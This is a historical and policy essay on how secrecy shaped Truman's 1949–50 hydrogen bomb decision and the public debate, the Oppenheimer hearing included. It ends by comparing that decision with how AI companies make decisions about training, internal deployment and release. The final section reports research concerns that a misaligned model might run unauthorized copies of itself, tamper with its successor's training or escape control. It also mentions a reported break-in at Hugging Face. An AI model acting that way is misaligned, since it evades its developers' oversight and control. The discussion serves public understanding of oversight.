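The leaks also affected which arguments the public heard. By late January newspaper readers knew that a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the first ones might be possible. They could easily infer that the Soviet Union might build it, and Waithman wrote that Americans found this part of the argument simple. The GAC's case was harder to guess because it depended on comparing the Super with the existing arsenal. Truman had nearly twelve weeks between the AEC's memorandum and the announcement to publish a statement like the one the committee had outlined.

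### The wording of the announcement

The Special Committee discussed the public statement at its meeting on 31 January. The final version omitted a sentence in Acheson's draft about informing the people. Louis Johnson wanted the announcement played down. Lilienthal, who opposed the decision, supplied the word "continue". He may have hoped to limit the damage to the country's reputation that he had predicted in November.

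The final text, as published by the American Presidency Project, an online archive, has five sentences and uses "continue" three times. Truman begins with his duty as Commander in Chief to see that the country can defend itself. He says he has therefore told the AEC to continue developing all kinds of atomic weapons, including the "so-called hydrogen or superbomb." He adds that this work will be consistent with the American program for peace and security, and will continue until there is a satisfactory plan for international control. The last sentence says the government will also continue to examine "all those factors" that affect peace and security. This was the only hint of the review that Truman had ordered from the State and Defense departments.

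The statement was accurate, because Los Alamos had been studying the hydrogen bomb for years. But it did not reveal that there had been a choice, that most AEC commissioners had advised against the weapon, or that nobody knew whether it would work. It contained almost nothing from the GAC's outline, not even a description of what the bomb would do. The 513 members of Congress outside the Joint Committee depended on the same text.

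In his secret letter to Lilienthal, Truman wrote that he would announce the government's intention "to continue work to determine the feasibility of a thermonuclear weapon". The announcement did not mention feasibility. This omission was important, although Wellerstein treats the letter and the announcement as saying the same thing apart from an added clause on secrecy. Robert Bacher, a physicist and former AEC commissioner, drew the natural conclusion in a speech in Los Angeles on 27 March. He said that since the President had told the AEC to continue, one could assume that the government regarded the development as "both possible and feasible".

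McMahon gave the public an even more confident picture. He told the Senate on 2 February that scientists felt surer of success than they had felt about the atomic bomb in 1940. Three weeks later Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, privately told the Military Liaison Committee the opposite. McMahon may have believed what he said, because the scientists he knew best were enthusiasts, but hardly anyone who knew better was free to correct him.

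Newspapers treated the announcement as momentous despite the effort to play it down. *The New York Times* ran the headline "Truman Orders Hydrogen Bomb Built" across four columns, and Waithman told his British readers that the AEC would proceed with manufacture. Both had misread Truman's January order, though his secret order of 10 March soon made the headline more accurate.

### The ban on official information

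In his letter to Lilienthal, Truman also directed "that no further official information be made public on it without my approval". Wellerstein calls this a gag order and sees it as a further consequence of Johnson's broadcast.

The law on restricted data already protected technical secrets, but Truman's ban covered any official information about the hydrogen bomb, including facts that would not have helped anyone design one. Private citizens were still free to speak, but most people who understood the subject well worked for the government, advised it or held a clearance. The AEC had wanted the President to state the essential facts so that people would not have to rely on conjecture, but he published very few and forbade officials to add to them.

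In his article of 10 February, Waithman told readers that about fifteen and a half pounds (seven kilograms) of tritium could produce an explosion equal to a million tons of TNT, and that a larger amount might produce one of twenty million tons. The first figure is roughly right if all the tritium fuses with deuterium. But seven kilograms is far more tritium than the Hanford reactors could have made in several years, and to make it the United States would have had to forgo the plutonium for more than eighty atomic bombs.

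Waithman also had the design partly wrong, because the Super's main fuel was to be deuterium. His more serious problem was that he could not find out how many atomic bombs the country would have to forgo to make tritium. That number was central to the policy choice, but it was a technical secret because it depended on how the reactors worked and how much plutonium a bomb contained. The government could have revealed that the choice existed without any technical risk, but it would have been harder to publish everything needed to judge the choice well.

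### The debate after 31 January

Public debate about the hydrogen bomb, often said not to have happened, mostly came after the decision to develop it. The first detailed articles appeared only about two weeks before Truman announced the decision in early 1950. Senators, physicists and journalists argued about the weapon for months after the announcement, but without much of the information that had been available to Truman.

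Bundy also writes that nobody audibly complained about the way the decision had been made. But Galison and Bernstein found that many scientists deplored the closed process and the secrecy that had prevented a public discussion. The general press was much more favorable, and Waithman reported that almost everyone with access to it thought Truman was right. The Senate majority leader, Scott Lucas, prayed that the country would never have to use the bomb. *U.S. Scientists Work On a Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), a report in an Oregon newspaper, says that the Joint Committee called for "utmost speed" and that Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American plan for international control in 1946, called the decision wise. The editors of The Nation were among the dissenters, as the magazine recalls in *President Truman Announces the US Will Seek to Develop a Hydrogen Bomb*.

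Congress mainly argued about whether to try again for an agreement with the Soviet Union. In his speech on 2 February, McMahon proposed that the United States cut its yearly military spending from $15 billion to $5 billion for five years. The $10 billion saved each year would go to peaceful atomic energy and economic aid around the world, including in the Soviet Union. In return, other countries would have to accept effective atomic control and cut their arms spending by two-thirds. The proposal was consistent with his earlier hope that public horror of the bomb would lead to international control. Another member of the Joint Committee, Senator Millard Tydings, called for a world disarmament conference.

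Waithman expected public feeling to lead soon to a new attempt at an agreement, but Acheson had already ruled one out by the time the article appeared. At a press conference reported by The Charlotte News (1950) on 8 February, he said that four years of trying had shown that agreement was not possible, and that the way to peace was to build up strong areas such as Western Europe and Japan. In private his staff were less certain, and a month later Nitze and Smyth were still discussing a moratorium. The public did not know that a review was under way.

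### What the scientists could discuss

In February Hans Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly appealed to the government to adopt a policy of not using the bomb first. Arguing about when a country might use such a weapon required no secret information, but Bethe, who had briefed the GAC on the Super's technical difficulties in October, could not tell the public what the committee had concluded. Its report stayed secret for many years. Bundy refers readers to the text in Herbert York's mid-1970s book *The Advisors*.

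Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first proposed the wartime atomic project, warned in a radio discussion that February that hydrogen bombs could be made to spread deadly radioactivity, and that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everyone on earth. Bacher, without naming Szilard, called a similar claim "one of the real scare stories". He said that exploding 500 tons of heavy hydrogen was very unlikely, but did not call it impossible.

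The government had studied the danger of radioactivity, but listeners could not compare its results with the figure in Szilard's warning, 500 tons of deuterium. Fusing that much would release about as much energy as 500 twenty-megaton bombs, judging by reaction energies that Bethe published that spring. Strauss had privately assured Truman in November that dangerously polluting the atmosphere would take many hundreds of Supers. The two estimates are of the same order, though they are not strictly comparable because Szilard was thinking of bombs designed to spread radioactivity.

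*Scientific American* published the most detailed technical articles. In its March issue, the physicist Louis Ridenour explained that a fission bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium and that the amount of deuterium would determine the size of the explosion. These details went beyond what the GAC had proposed to release. He also argued that a bomb suited only to large targets would be more useful to the Soviet Union, because the United States had several such targets and the Soviet Union had one or two. He wrote flatly that the bomb could be made, a much stronger claim than the government's experts were making in secret.

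The AEC censored Bethe's article for the April issue of *Scientific American*. Officials seized and burned 3,000 copies in March, according to *H-Bomb "Secret" Explodes*, a short history of the government's later attempt to suppress another article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine then printed a version the AEC allowed, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted part of it in its study.

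Bethe could still explain a good deal in the approved version. He compared the speeds of the reactions between different forms of hydrogen and showed that a bomb could not set the atmosphere on fire because radiation would carry the heat away faster than the reactions produced it. He calculated that a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb would destroy most buildings within 10 miles and cause fatal burns at 20 miles or more. He was more cautious than Ridenour, writing that finding a practical way to ignite the fuel would take much research and considerable time. On several technical points he referred to Ridenour's article, perhaps to show that the information was already in print.

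Bethe could therefore describe the weapon and say that it might be difficult to make, but secrecy prevented a discussion of why. Bacher told his audience that the exact roles of deuterium and tritium were secret and that "we can have no discussion of them". He compared igniting the bomb to lighting a fire at twenty below zero with icy green wood and very little kindling. This gave listeners a fair idea of the problem, but no way to judge whether the country would have to give up a few atomic bombs or several dozen to supply the kindling.

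### What the Joint Committee published

In the autumn of 1949, McMahon told the Joint Committee's staff to study the hydrogen bomb and international control. Their study, published after Bacher's speech, contained only unclassified information. The staff asked sixteen main questions and answered almost none of them, though they said many of the answers were obvious.

One question was whether the hydrogen bomb would be militarily decisive. The staff quoted Bethe, who thought the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs was as great as the step from ordinary explosives to atomic bombs, and Bacher, who thought laymen had "grossly overrated" the weapon. To help settle the disagreement, the staff suggested asking how many atomic bombs would match one hydrogen bomb and how much bomb material the country would give up to make it. DuBridge had estimated both in his secret letter to Lilienthal in December,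 but the public had no estimates. His later proved too favorable to the hydrogen bomb.

The staff came close to the main argument for the Fermi–Rabi proposal. They observed that it might be easier to agree never to make a weapon than to give one up, so the chance for such an agreement might be lost once the hydrogen bomb existed. They then asked how inspectors could find deuterium plants, whether aerial photographs would help and whether an international agency should survey lithium deposits.

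All of these questions concerned materials and factories. The staff did not ask whether countries could instead ban tests and detect violations from outside. One likely reason is that how the United States had detected the Soviet explosion was still secret, and everything published had to be unclassified. The public could therefore read in 1950 that it might be best to agree to stop the weapon before anyone had made it, but not that American instruments might make such an agreement possible without inspectors.

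## Arguments for and against deciding such questions in secret

On the day of Truman's announcement, the Society for Social Responsibility in Science sent him a telegram urging him to decide nothing until the public had thoroughly discussed the hydrogen bomb. *The H-Bomb Crisis*, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter of 14 February 1950, reprints the telegram with several other protests.

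People who object to secret decisions usually make two arguments. The first is that a few people have no right to settle such a question in secret. Someone can hold this view and still think Truman chose correctly. The second is that secrecy makes mistakes more likely. In Truman's case, this argument depends on how secrecy affected the advice he received.

### The defense of a secret decision

The defense of secrecy has five premises: the law made an elected President responsible for the decision, the facts were dangerous to share, an adversary was listening, time was short, and the public would probably have agreed anyway.

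The first premise is legally sound. Voters had elected Truman in November 1948, and the Atomic Energy Act required his consent before anyone could produce bombs. Time reported him as saying that the decision was his alone. He also announced what he had decided, whereas Roosevelt kept his 1942 decision to build an atomic bomb secret, according to an article comparing the two (Oxford University Press, 2013). But voters can hold a president responsible only for what they know about. They did not know about the order of 10 March or the advice Truman had rejected, and he never ran for office again.

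Sharing the weapon's design would have been dangerous, and the government probably had the public's consent to keep it secret. When Gallup asked in October 1946 whether the United Nations Security Council should control the secret of making atomic bombs, about three-quarters of Americans preferred that the United States keep it. But the poll concerned giving the secret to other countries, not whether the government should hide from Americans that it had a choice to make. All five AEC commissioners had told Truman that he could discuss the hydrogen bomb in general terms without giving away secrets.

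The Soviet Union had learned more about the Super from Klaus Fuchs than most members of Congress knew, so secrecy about the design came too late to keep the early ideas from Soviet physicists. News that the Americans were considering the weapon might still have helped Moscow, but Senator Johnson had already disclosed it.

A better version of this premise is that a public argument would have shown Soviet leaders how divided Americans were. Acheson seems to have shared this concern after the decision. He told reporters on 8 February that a study of the bomb's implications by a group of private citizens was neither necessary nor desirable. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that he feared any appearance of indecision would undermine his policy of negotiating only from strength. This would be a good reason for discretion during negotiations, because the other side could wait for the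 doubters to win, but Acheson was not negotiating and had no plans to start.

The time pressure was mostly political. The months of deliberation had hardly slowed the work at Los Alamos, so research could have continued during a public debate. Truman hurried partly because he wanted to decide before such a debate developed, so defenders of secrecy cannot cite his hurry as the reason there was no time for one.

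### What the polls of early 1950 can show

The fifth premise has the best evidence. In the poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent favored building the bomb. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the wartime atomic project, said publicly that he was very unhappy to reach the same conclusion. "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race," Time quoted him as saying. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted a review of the whole policy, acknowledged that nearly everyone thought the country had to try to build the weapon.

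Polls about negotiating with the Soviet Union are harder to interpret. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a thesis on public opinion and nuclear arms control, collects these polls from Gallup and the National Opinion Research Center.

| Date in 1950 | Polling organization | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the announcement | Gallup | Should we try again for an agreement with Russia on the atomic bomb "before we try to make a Hydrogen bomb"? | 49 percent said we should |
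| Just after the announcement | Gallup | Should we try again for an agreement with Russia covering both bombs? | 69 percent said we should |
| March | National Opinion Research Center | Should the government do "any more than it is doing" to reach an agreement with Russia on the atomic bomb? | 25 percent said it should do more |
| June | National Opinion Research Center | Should all countries agree "at the present time" to international control of atomic energy? | 58 percent said yes, 31 percent no |

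Graham treats the rise from 49 to 69 percent as a dramatic change of attitude in response to Truman's announcement. Among college graduates, support rose from 50 to 79 percent. But the first poll question asked people to put talks ahead of the weapon, while the second allowed them to have both. This change in wording could account for much of the rise.

The March result shows how much the wording mattered. Only a quarter of the public wanted the government to do more, a few weeks after more than two-thirds had wanted it to try again. To answer the March question, people had to know what the government was already doing. Talks at the United Nations were still nominally under way, and many people may have thought they were serious. Of those who did want more, 29 percent could not say what the government should do.

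People who favored the bomb did not necessarily support Truman's decision to go ahead without first trying for an agreement. In the polls, 73 percent favored building it and 49 percent wanted to try for an agreement first, so if the samples were similar, at least 22 percent wanted both. Their position was close to that of Dean and Strauss, who had recommended secretly approaching Moscow before building the bomb.

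Most Americans still supported mutual restraint after the Soviet test. In October 1949 the National Opinion Research Center asked whether people would favor international control if the United States and all other countries had to stop making atomic bombs. By Graham's figures, 68 percent said yes and 22 percent said no. On the same terms, 57 percent would even have destroyed the existing bombs. But the question assumed a working system of control, which few people expected.

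A poll taken without a public debate mainly measures how people react to a headline. Eberhart (2020), first published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947, reported that 98 percent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb by August 1946, including people who had never heard of the United Nations. Graham found that over the following decades nearly everyone knew of nuclear weapons but very few knew any details. Gallup's respondents in January 1950 did not know that the GAC had opposed the hydrogen bomb, that the existing design might fail, or that making tritium would mean making fewer atomic bombs.

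The polls are therefore good evidence that Truman would have met little resistance, but weak evidence of what Americans would have thought after hearing the arguments. A debate might have changed few minds. Graham argues that opinion on these subjects was fairly stable and responded more to events than to experts' views. If so, a majority would probably still have favored building the bomb, though support for seeking an agreement first might have grown.

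Graham also argues that public support of 60 to 69 percent usually moves a government, even against powerful officials. February 1950 does not fit this rule well. Although 69 percent favored trying again with the Soviet Union, Truman told reporters on 9 February that he saw no need for a new approach and no use in getting steamed up. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists noted that public discussion slackened after this rebuke.

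Truman's advisers could have tested their assumptions about the public. In December 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes ordered a confidential national poll on controlling the atomic bomb and received the results within a day. Acheson could have ordered a similar poll after the *Washington Post* made the hydrogen bomb public in November 1949.

### Snow, Dahl and Scarry on decisions by a few

C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former government scientist, gave the best-known description of the problem in *Science and Government* (1961). He found it bizarre that in advanced industrial societies a handful of men make the "cardinal choices" in secret, and that those with the legal power to make them cannot know firsthand what they depend on. That description fits Truman, who had to rely on others to tell him whether the Super might work and what it would add.

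Snow's main example was from 1942, when Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, estimated how much German housing British bombers could destroy. Henry Tizard, a rival adviser, thought the figure was five times too high, and Snow reports that a survey after the war found it ten times too high. Lindemann won because he had Churchill's trust. Other people who knew both men disputed parts of Snow's account, but it is plausible that in a small secret group, a leader's favorite can be badly wrong without anyone being able to overrule him.

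The hydrogen bomb case fits this pattern only partly. Truman heard from several advisers who disagreed, and he did not rely on a single scientist. But nobody did the calculations that would have cast doubt on the design until after he had decided. A public debate would not have produced them, because they depended on secrets that the government had good reason to keep. Having more physicists with clearances might have produced them. Snow similarly wanted more scientists throughout government and did not expect the public to settle technical questions.

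The political scientist Robert Dahl was more concerned with who has the right to decide. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had handed nuclear policy to what Plato called guardians, a small group supposed to rule because it knows best. Dahl wrote that guardians would need moral as well as technical knowledge, and that weapons experts have no special knowledge of which risks are worth taking or how many deaths a policy can justify.

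This argument applies to both sides in 1949. The Joint Chiefs, who declared that the military reasons outweighed the moral ones, had no special authority on the moral question, and neither did the six GAC members who wanted the country to promise never to build the bomb. If Truman had accepted the six members' advice in secret, a different small group would have made the moral choice for everyone else.

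Dahl accepted that citizens must delegate many decisions. He objected when they could no longer judge how others used that power or take it back. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he suggested assembling about a thousand randomly chosen citizens to study a question for perhaps a year, with help from experts. Nobody could have organized such a panel between November 1949 and January 1950, and its members would have needed facts that were then secret. The panel would have suited the production decision better, because the first test was more than two years away.

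Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that nuclear weapons remove two checks on war. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war needs large numbers of soldiers, who can refuse to fight. With nuclear weapons, a president can kill millions of people without asking Congress or an army. On this view, a public debate in 1949 would not have made the hydrogen bomb legitimate, because a majority that approves building a weapon cannot agree in advance to every later use.

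One objection to Scarry is that Congress has funded nuclear weapons for decades and voters have kept electing presidents who held them. This public tolerance is some form of consent, but it is not the specific decision about war that the Constitution assigns to Congress. Scarry's argument is also mainly about who may use the weapons, so it has less bearing on whether Truman should have consulted the public before developing one.

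The Nation's editors raised a related objection in 1950, arguing that protecting the hydrogen bomb would require a vast security apparatus and repressive measures. If they were right, a largely secret decision was committing the public to more secrecy.

### Oppenheimer's plea for candor

Oppenheimer made the practical case against secrecy in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, a July 1953 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. He wanted the government to tell Americans what atomic weapons could do, roughly how many there were, how the numbers would change and where the Soviet Union stood, though he did not ask it to publish designs.

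Oppenheimer's best evidence concerned people who had had access to secret information. Earlier that year Truman, by then out of office, had publicly doubted that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer noted that a leading scientist and the general in charge of the wartime project had recently expressed the same doubt. If men with such access could reject well-established evidence, secrecy was keeping officials, as well as the public, from understanding the situation. He suggested that people had not thought about the subject properly because they could not talk about it.

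Robert Bacher argued against secrecy on democratic grounds in a Los Angeles speech in March 1950. The science reporter William Laurence's book *The Hell Bomb* opens with Bacher's remark that democracy can continue only if the citizen has "the information with which to make an intelligent decision".

Bundy objected to secrecy because it could lead to error. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that Truman "made the right decision" on the evidence before him, but that this evidence left out better choices. But he also thought public debate could be late, feeble and full of mistakes.

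The 1949 case partly supports the second complaint. Secrecy kept Kennan from knowing the size of the arsenal and scientists from explaining their reasons to one another. But Truman and Acheson both had the Fermi–Rabi proposal in writing, and secrecy did not stop them from asking about it.

### The hydrogen bomb charge against Oppenheimer

Secrecy can also lead to errors by making it risky to give unwelcome advice. Only people with clearances could take part in a secret debate, so the government could exclude an opponent by withdrawing his clearance, as it did with Oppenheimer in 1954.

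By then Strauss was chairman of the AEC. In November 1953 William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his brief for the bomb in 1949, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. On 23 December Kenneth Nichols, now the AEC's general manager, sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. Nichols wrote that the commission had "no other recourse" but to suspend Oppenheimer's clearance, according to the AEC's record of the case.

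Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and the false story he had told security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. In the last charge, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, kept opposing it after Truman's decision, helped persuade other scientists not to work on it and slowed its development.

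Oppenheimer (1954), in *Oppenheimer Replies*, answered the letter on 4 March and denied having urged anyone to stay away from the project. At the hearing, which began on 12 April, Roger Robb asked him whether the GAC had opposed the Super for all time. Oppenheimer replied that the members had told the AEC in discussion that their opposition "could not be an unqualified and permanent" one. This spoken qualification did little to help him against the written majority annex.

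Witnesses also testified about whether Oppenheimer's advice had been good. In testimony reproduced by Time, Luis Alvarez told the board that Oppenheimer had shown "exceedingly poor judgment". Alvarez had feared that Americans would wake up to headlines about a hydrogen bomb explosion off the coast of Siberia. This was a reasonable argument for building the bomb, but it had no obvious bearing on whether Oppenheimer could keep a secret.

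The three-man board, chaired by Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, voted two to one on 27 May against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members considered him loyal. Gray and Thomas Morgan, the majority, rejected the charge that he had urged scientists not to work on the hydrogen bomb. But they held that the project would have moved faster with his enthusiastic support, and they found his conduct disturbing enough to raise doubts about employing him in future. Ward Evans, the only scientist on the board, dissented. He saw no evidence that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb's development.

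The AEC's commissioners upheld the result on 29 June by four votes to one, but for different reasons. Strauss and two others wrote that Oppenheimer had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb and that they gave it no weight, relying instead on his associations and what they called defects of character. Thomas Murray went further and judged him disloyal. Henry Smyth, who had also opposed Strauss over the Super in 1949, dissented. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the AEC had not followed its own rules.

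### Gray's standard and later advice

The most important part of the case for other advisers was Gray's standard that officials should be sure anyone advising them on such matters had "a genuine conviction" that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy observed that this would have made agreement with the Strategic Air Command a condition of employment, and that even President Eisenhower would have failed the test.

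Gray's concern was serious, since a government needs to know that its advisers want the country to be safe. But his standard required them to believe beforehand that the strongest possible offensive force made the country safer. The GAC had been asked to consider that question, and Oppenheimer and Strauss disagreed about it. An adviser held to Gray's standard could not honestly report that a new weapon would do more harm than good.

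Scientists immediately saw the danger in the charges against Oppenheimer. The Federation of American Scientists reported that 492 people had signed a petition supporting him and that 214 scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory had written to the AEC. The council of the American Physical Society compared bringing charges over policy disagreements to Soviet practice. Most of the statements addressed the charge that he had lacked enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, which is understandable, because nobody could know in advance how much enthusiasm would be required.

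No one can measure how much frank advice the government lost, because people leave no record of what they decided not to say. Other opponents of the bomb may also have suffered for their views. Galison and Bernstein report that, by some accounts, Conant's opposition kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences. But a U.S. president who wanted dissenting advice could still get it. Rabi and Bethe both advised Eisenhower in the later 1950s, when his science advisers supported talks on a test ban that Strauss and Teller opposed.

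The hearing also affected what people later believed about 1949. The AEC published the transcript in June 1954, which gave the public far more detail about the debate than it had received in 1950. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant had all changed their positions, sometimes more than once, but an adversarial hearing gave each witness a reason to sound more consistent than he had been. Galison and Bernstein warn that relying on the transcript makes the history look like a contest between two fixed camps.

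### Arrangements between secrecy and open debate

A government that cannot publish everything can still give outsiders clearance to see its secrets. On 5 February 1950 the council of the Federation of American Scientists asked Truman for a high-level commission like the one that had drafted the American plan for international control in 1946. Truman refused, and Acheson said he would not know where to find qualified people who were not already working on the subject for the government.

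Acheson had chaired the 1946 committee. Its consultants, including the telephone executive Chester Barnard, finished in about two months, and the State Department published their report over Bernard Baruch's objections. Barnard was still available, since Acheson's department showed him a draft of NSC-68 a month after the press conference. If Truman had appointed such a group when he received the AEC's memorandum of 9 November, it could have reported by about 9 January, ten days before he made up his mind. It might have connected the physics of the bomb with the detection of tests, something no agency's staff did.

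Recorded dissent would help a president see where his advisers disagree. The GAC recorded its disagreements fairly well in two annexes, though it left out Seaborg's letter. The 1954 hearing shows that written dissent also needs protection, because a prosecutor can quote it years later. A rule that clearance reviews may not consider honest policy advice would have removed the last charge against Oppenheimer. It would not have saved his clearance, since the AEC's majority claimed to have ignored that charge.

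Delayed publication lets others judge the advice after the danger has passed. The government did not release the GAC's report until 1974, after Fermi and Oppenheimer had died. York, who examined it the next year in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, thought the committee's advice had been basically correct. The report would have been much more useful if published soon after the first tests of two-stage bombs, when people were arguing about a test ban. But advisers who expect their words to be published within a few years may write more cautiously.

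The government could also have disclosed the choice it faced while keeping the bomb's design secret, as the GAC recommended. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1950 study showed that officials could explain the main questions using only unclassified facts, although it appeared after Truman had decided. Disclosure before the decision would have answered part of Dahl's objection by letting citizens express a view in time. They would still have had to trust the government's secret figures on tritium and the stockpile. A panel of outsiders with security clearances could have checked those figures and told the public whether the government's summary was fair.

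## Decisions about advanced AI taken by a few people

In October 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, allowed a few outsiders to examine its secrets and report on them to the public. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, received workspace, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Nobody had a comparable role during the hydrogen bomb debate. Everyone who could check the AEC's or the Pentagon's figures worked for the government or advised it in secret.

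At Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies, small groups of executives decide whether to train each new model, whether to use it for the company's own work before anyone else has it (internal deployment), and whether to release it. They base these decisions partly on facts that they keep to themselves. But the public uses AI and argues about it every day, whereas Americans could not read about the hydrogen bomb on a front page until 1949, about ten weeks before Truman announced his decision.

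| Question | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Advanced AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | One elected president | Executives of several companies, each for their own |
| What do outsiders know? | Little about the choice until the press pieced it together | A good deal about the risks and the released models, little about training methods and the strongest internal models |
| Does dissent reach those who decide? | Yes, though Truman did not let the scientists answer the Joint Chiefs | Yes, and some of it reaches the public too |
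| Does anyone study the alternatives? | Nobody studied the Fermi–Rabi pledge | Rival companies discuss agreed limits in public but have not adopted any |
| Does a rival's progress settle the matter? | Largely | It keeps the companies going, but they have sometimes held models back |

### Whether AI resembles a nuclear weapon

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the step from AI as capable as people to AI far beyond them with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. He expected the American government to take charge of developing AI within a few years, in a secret national project. Later in 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to build AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking.

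In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think China would see it as a threat and might sabotage it. They prefer a comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each country holds back from seizing a monopoly because it knows its rivals could disable its AI systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the nuclear model in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think that restricting it to a few trusted groups would be hard to enforce and would itself concentrate power.

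A state-run project to build advanced AI would restore much of the 1949 arrangement, with one president in charge and a legal power to classify the results. It would also give voters someone to hold responsible. So far it is only a proposal. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, an AI program for scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but private companies still build the leading models.

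The hydrogen bomb and advanced AI differ most in their uses. The GAC could say that the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use, so the country would lose only military power by giving it up. Holding back an AI model also means losing its peaceful uses. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. A company that keeps such a model to itself may be protecting the public, but it is also withholding something that many people could use well.

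This difference weakens the case for secrecy about AI as a whole. It does less to excuse how companies make particular decisions, because a useful technology can still impose serious risks on people who had no say in the decision.

### Who can approve training, internal use and release

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a group of employees reviews a model's dangerous capabilities and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision on deploying a model to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Formal power in each company therefore belongs to a handful of people, as it did in the Special Committee, though many more employees supply the evidence.

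American law does not require a company to get anyone's permission to train an AI model, whereas the AEC needed the President's consent to produce bombs.

Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb with one letter, but no single person can decide for the whole AI industry. If the head of OpenAI stopped training new models, Anthropic, Google and others could carry on. One company's refusal, whether wise or mistaken, therefore has less effect than it would if that company were the only one developing advanced AI.

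The people who decide also have money at stake. In August 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Anthropic has since done so. Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Some commercial interest existed in 1949, when Ernest Lawrence's laboratory had a reactor to promote, but Truman and the AEC's commissioners did not stand to gain financially from the Super. But a company that sells AI to the public also has a commercial reason for caution, because it can lose customers if its models misbehave.

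Internal deployment of AI models receives less attention than public release, although it may carry more of the risk. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, argued that companies might keep their best models in-house and use them to speed up their own research. People could then lose control of a model before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Even if the model behaved well, the company could gain enormous power without the public or the government noticing. They recommended that companies write rules for internal use and share information about it with selected outsiders, including governments.

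Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives examples of the first danger. A badly aligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from its developers', might run unauthorized copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Outside testers used to examine mainly the finished model shortly before release. They could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because that behavior arose much earlier in development.

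The stages of an AI program are harder to separate than those of the hydrogen bomb. Manley doubted in 1949 that a country could develop the Super and then avoid building it, but a design on paper at Los Alamos could not do anything by itself. A company that trains a model and uses it internally exposes itself, and possibly others, to what the model does. Deciding later not to release the model does not undo that exposure.

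Some people inside the companies nevertheless see internal deployment as the safer course. Mills reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to reserve their most capable future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal would at least prevent criminals from using them, but it would also leave the strongest AI with the fewest people and give the public fewer chances to discover what it could do.

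### What evaluators may see and publish

The public knows far more about the dangers of AI than it knew about the Super in 1949. The GAC's report stayed secret until 1974, while AI companies publish safety reports on their models, sometimes with unflattering results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR wrote that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

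Later in the year METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a question closer to the companies' trade secrets. This time the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic explained that the missing information could have helped other AI developers move faster.

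That is a reasonable ground for secrecy if one thinks the industry is already moving too fast. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outside readers cannot tell which purpose a particular deletion served. The AEC's secrecy about tritium had made it similarly hard to judge the cost of the Super.

Legislators have not received the missing information either. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked about the deletions. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The AEC, by contrast, had to keep the Joint Committee informed. No committee of Congress has a comparable standing right to the secrets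 of AI companies, so in this respect elected representatives are worse off now.

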